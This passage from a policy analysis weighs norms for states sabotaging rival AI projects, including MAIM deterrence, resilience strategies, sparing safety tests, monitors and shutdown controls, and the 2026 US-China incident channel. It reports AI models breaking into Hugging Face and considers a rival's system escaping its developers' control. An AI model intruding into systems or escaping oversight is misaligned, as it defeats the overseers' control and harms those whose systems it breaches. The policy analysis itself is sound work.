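| Condition | How well a threat of AI sabotage meets it |
|---|---|
| A state cannot do the dangerous thing without crossing the line | Uncertain, since developers can make a finished model much more capable without training a new one |
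| Rivals can see when a state crosses the line | Poorly, if the line is automated AI research inside ordinary data centres |
| Both sides know where the line is | Poorly, because AI systems take over research gradually |
| The threatening state is able to act | Able to cause delay, but probably not to stop a project |
| It is willing to act | Doubtful for open attacks, which could start a war |
| The threatened harm outweighs the prize | Doubtful, if leaders think the prize is lasting dominance |
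| The target weighs gains against losses | Probably, though fear could lead it to gamble |

A gradual advance is especially hard to deter because no single step would seem worth a confrontation. A laboratory might, for example, let AI systems do 60 per cent of its research one month and 65 per cent the next. MIRI also finds MAIM's argument circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but may not know when to carry out the threat without them.

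MIRI's remedy is to draw the line earlier, at things rivals can see, such as making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. This would prevent anyone from developing advanced AI, at least for a time, and would delay some of its benefits.

An early line also requires a stronger threat. In the earlier MAIM calculation, a bid for dominance had a prize of 10 and a cost of 1, the safer path was worth 4, and a 50 per cent chance of sabotage was enough to deter the bid. If an early line ruled out many harmless projects too, the safer path might be worth only 2, and rivals would need a 70 per cent chance of stopping the bid. They could probably reach that only by openly attacking chip plants and data centres, which would cross the threshold. A late line permits useful work and suits covert methods, but rivals may not see when a developer crosses it.

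Barnett and Scher suggest ways to make either kind of line easier to police. A threat of sabotage is stable only if rivals can detect and disrupt a dangerous project before its owner finishes it. States could give rivals more time to do so by dismantling some of their own data centres, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922. They could also agree early on not to put data centres in bunkers or submarines, and to track where AI chips are. Agreements against hiding would help counter the secrecy that a tolerant norm encourages. They would also be useful under a prohibition, because a state that can see its rival's computers has less reason to break into them.

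Barnett and Scher also argue that each attack reveals a weakness the victim can then repair, so a threat that relies on repeated sabotage may weaken over time.

### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr proposes almost the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would formally commit not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, while learning as much as possible about each other's projects, investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and making their societies and AI industries hard to damage. He calls the result Resilient Equilibrium. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, and treats the promises as a starting point for other measures.

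The proposal assumes that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. If so, no single month will decide the race, and governments will have less reason to panic. They will also have more rounds ahead, which raises δ and makes a promise easier to keep. Mazarr expects the main danger to be separate incidents in which criminals misuse AI or a model does damage on its own. OpenAI's models caused such an incident in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face. But he also notes that leaders may act on a belief in a sudden breakthrough even if it is wrong. AI has advanced fast enough since then to make that belief easier to hold.

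Two parts of the plan work against the promise. Learning as much as possible about China's projects would mean breaking into Chinese networks, which Beijing could mistake for preparation for sabotage. Mazarr also recommends hiding and dispersing parts of the American AI industry, which would make it harder for China to see that the United States was keeping its word. Both governments would also need to state that the promise covers covert sabotage, because a promise not to "pre-empt" might rule out missile strikes but still allow data corruption.

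Frelinger and Mueller put resilience first without depending on a promise. Their Rideout strategy aims to avoid disaster however the race develops, rather than to win or slow it. It does this partly by protecting AI developers and partly by preparing to counter new weapons that a rival's AI might make possible. Washington could start on its own, whether or not Beijing approved.

Resilience fits well with a prohibition, because an attack that achieves less is less tempting. If spare chips and copies of a half-trained model reduced T from 5 to 3.5, governments could keep the agreement with much less trust, provided the protection also worked against missiles. The ability to counter AI-enabled weapons would also help, because it would make a rival's breakthrough less likely to be decisive and so weaken the case for a preventive attack.

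### Targets to leave alone

Governments that cannot agree to stop sabotage might still agree to spare certain targets. The best candidates are systems whose failure would endanger the saboteur too. These include the equipment and records developers use for safety testing, the monitors for dangerous AI behaviour, shutdown controls, and the lines governments use to talk in a crisis.

Earlier international agreements offer useful precedents. The 1972 treaty that limited missile defences also forbade the United States and the Soviet Union to interfere with the satellites and other technical means each used to check the other's compliance. In 1971 the two countries had promised to tell each other at once about signs of interference with their missile warning systems if it could create a risk of nuclear war. In 2015 a UN group of experts agreed on norms for cyberspace, including that states should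 not harm each other's computer emergency response teams, which help victims of cyberattacks. In return, states should not use those teams to carry out attacks.

A rule of this kind should hold more easily than a general prohibition, because a state gains little by wrecking a rival's safety tests and could suffer if a dangerous model escaped. If the gain from cheating were 0.2, governments would need to place a weight of only 0.33 on the future, even if they caught just one cheat in five. The gain could be larger, though, if a saboteur made a safe model appear to fail its tests so that the developer postponed its release. Developers would also learn to distrust genuine warnings.

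The rule could also protect the work that rivals fear most. Testing a model for dangerous abilities often involves eliciting them, and a developer might move capability research into its "safety" cluster to shield it. The UN rule on emergency teams suggests withdrawing protection from any facility that its owner misuses. Keeping the list short would also help, because test records, monitors and shutdown controls are fairly easy to identify, whereas "alignment research" could cover half of a laboratory's work.

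Publishing a list of the protected systems' addresses would be unwise because it would help any state that meant to cheat. Governments could instead describe the systems by what they do, and leave it to intruders to withdraw from any they come across.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

None of these ideas is yet part of an agreement, but the US and China have started to talk. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes the talks that Trump and Xi agreed on in May as the first between the two governments on AI under the Trump administration. On 20 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent kept chip export controls out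 of the discussion.

Later that week, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up the incident channel and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements of the channel, which are nearly identical, but the White House wrote of "SI incidents" and Beijing of "AI incidents". SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for all artificial intelligence. The difference would be trivial if the channel were only a telephone line, but it would matter a great deal in a norm that allowed sabotage of superintelligence projects, because Beijing might read the American term as covering every AI company in China.

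In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China expected to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But the talks include no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). The two countries' leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that they discussed superintelligence without agreeing on a definition, and that Washington had tightened its chip controls just before the meeting.

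The channel is best suited to warnings about accidents. Bessent wants each side to be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models. If one of those models broke into a foreign laboratory, a call within hours could stop the victim's government from blaming the wrong country. A government could also use the line to ask about a suspicious failure. A denial would prove little, but asking would show that the victim had noticed and give the other side a chance to stop.

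Much of this depends on arrangements that neither government has made public. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that nobody had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and act on what they find, support from the two leaders will produce "a channel rather than a process".

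A promise to protect the channel from sabotage would be a natural start, since both governments have just agreed to build it. The talks on testing could then extend the promise to safety tests and monitors. A ban on covert sabotage might fit better with the military crisis talks, although intelligence agencies would have to take part, because they would probably carry out any sabotage. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, the leaders also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. If that applied to retaliation for cyberattacks, it would rule out the automatic responses that are most likely to punish an innocent state. The talks are least able to deliver declared limits now, because both governments would have to agree on what counts as a forbidden project.

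Calls to pace AI development could supply part of that definition. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) suggests that developers might wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Whether a developer had waited that long would be a clearer question for a rival than whether it was seeking dominance. However, Amodei proposes American legislation, which would not bind China.

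A compulsory wait would also make sabotage more harmful. If the American lead is seven months, the wait would use up two or three of them. Sabotage that cut the lead by another two months would leave only two or three, and Congress would face pressure to abandon the wait. Americans who want their developers to slow down therefore have a strong interest in stopping covert interference with them.

### Comparing the norms

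The table compares the three norms as governments would probably practise them, so it allows for some cheating under a prohibition.

| | Prohibition | Silent toleration | Declared limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Little, and only from violations | Usually weeks or months, mainly for the leader | Similar for forbidden projects, or longer if the threat itself deters them |
| Safety work | The leader can keep more of its time for testing | The leader is likely to cut testing to catch up | Better than silence if rivals really do spare careful projects |
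| Secrecy | Developers have the least reason to hide harmless work | Every developer has reason to hide its lead | Developers of permitted projects gain from openness, others from hiding |
| Retaliation | Fewer incidents, but more pressure to punish each one | Victims can let incidents pass, but have no agreed stopping point | A clearer stopping point, with disputes about which projects qualify |
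| War | Removes one alternative to a military strike | May replace a strike, or lead the target to harden and hide | Similar to silence, with a risk that public threats turn into ultimatums |

A prohibition looks like the best option in its effects on safety work and secrecy, and it would let rivals move only slightly faster, because covert sabotage does little to slow them. It would also leave fewer occasions for a mistake, even if states sometimes broke it. If each act had a 1 per cent chance of starting a war, two violations a year would create a risk of about 10 per cent over five years, compared with about 40 per cent for ten tolerated acts a year. These numbers are invented, and the gap would be smaller if tolerance made each act less provocative.

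Prohibition is hardest to defend when the alternative to sabotage is war. A government close to bombing a rival's data centre might settle for sabotage if the norm allowed it, which would be the lesser evil. This is a good reason to react mildly to a breach in an emergency, but a weaker reason to permit sabotage in advance, because permission would also apply in the much more common cases where nobody was about to attack.

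Governments could combine a general prohibition with the list of protected targets. International law already treats war this way. The UN Charter forbids states to attack each other, and the Geneva Conventions still protect hospitals and prisoners when they do. Under a similar norm for AI, corrupting a rival's training run would be a violation, corrupting its shutdown controls would be a much more serious one, and a victim that retaliated would still have to spare the attacker's shutdown controls. Critics could object that rules for sabotage make it seem normal, as people have objected to the laws of war, but wounded soldiers are better off when both armies have promised not to shell hospitals.

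Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone unless the world slows down might still prefer declared limits, because to them even a small chance that sabotage would stop a reckless project could outweigh a higher risk of war. But this argument works only if sabotage slows every developer near the frontier, which covert methods seem unlikely to do. It also depends on both governments agreeing on what counts as reckless, and if they could agree on that, they might be able to ban such projects openly.

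The hardest case for a prohibition is a rival's system that is already escaping its developers' control. The threatened state could use the incident channel to demand a shutdown and offer help. If the rival refused or could not act in time, the plea of necessity might excuse an attack on that system. The attacker would have to explain itself afterwards, which would be easier if it had warned the rival first and targeted only that system.
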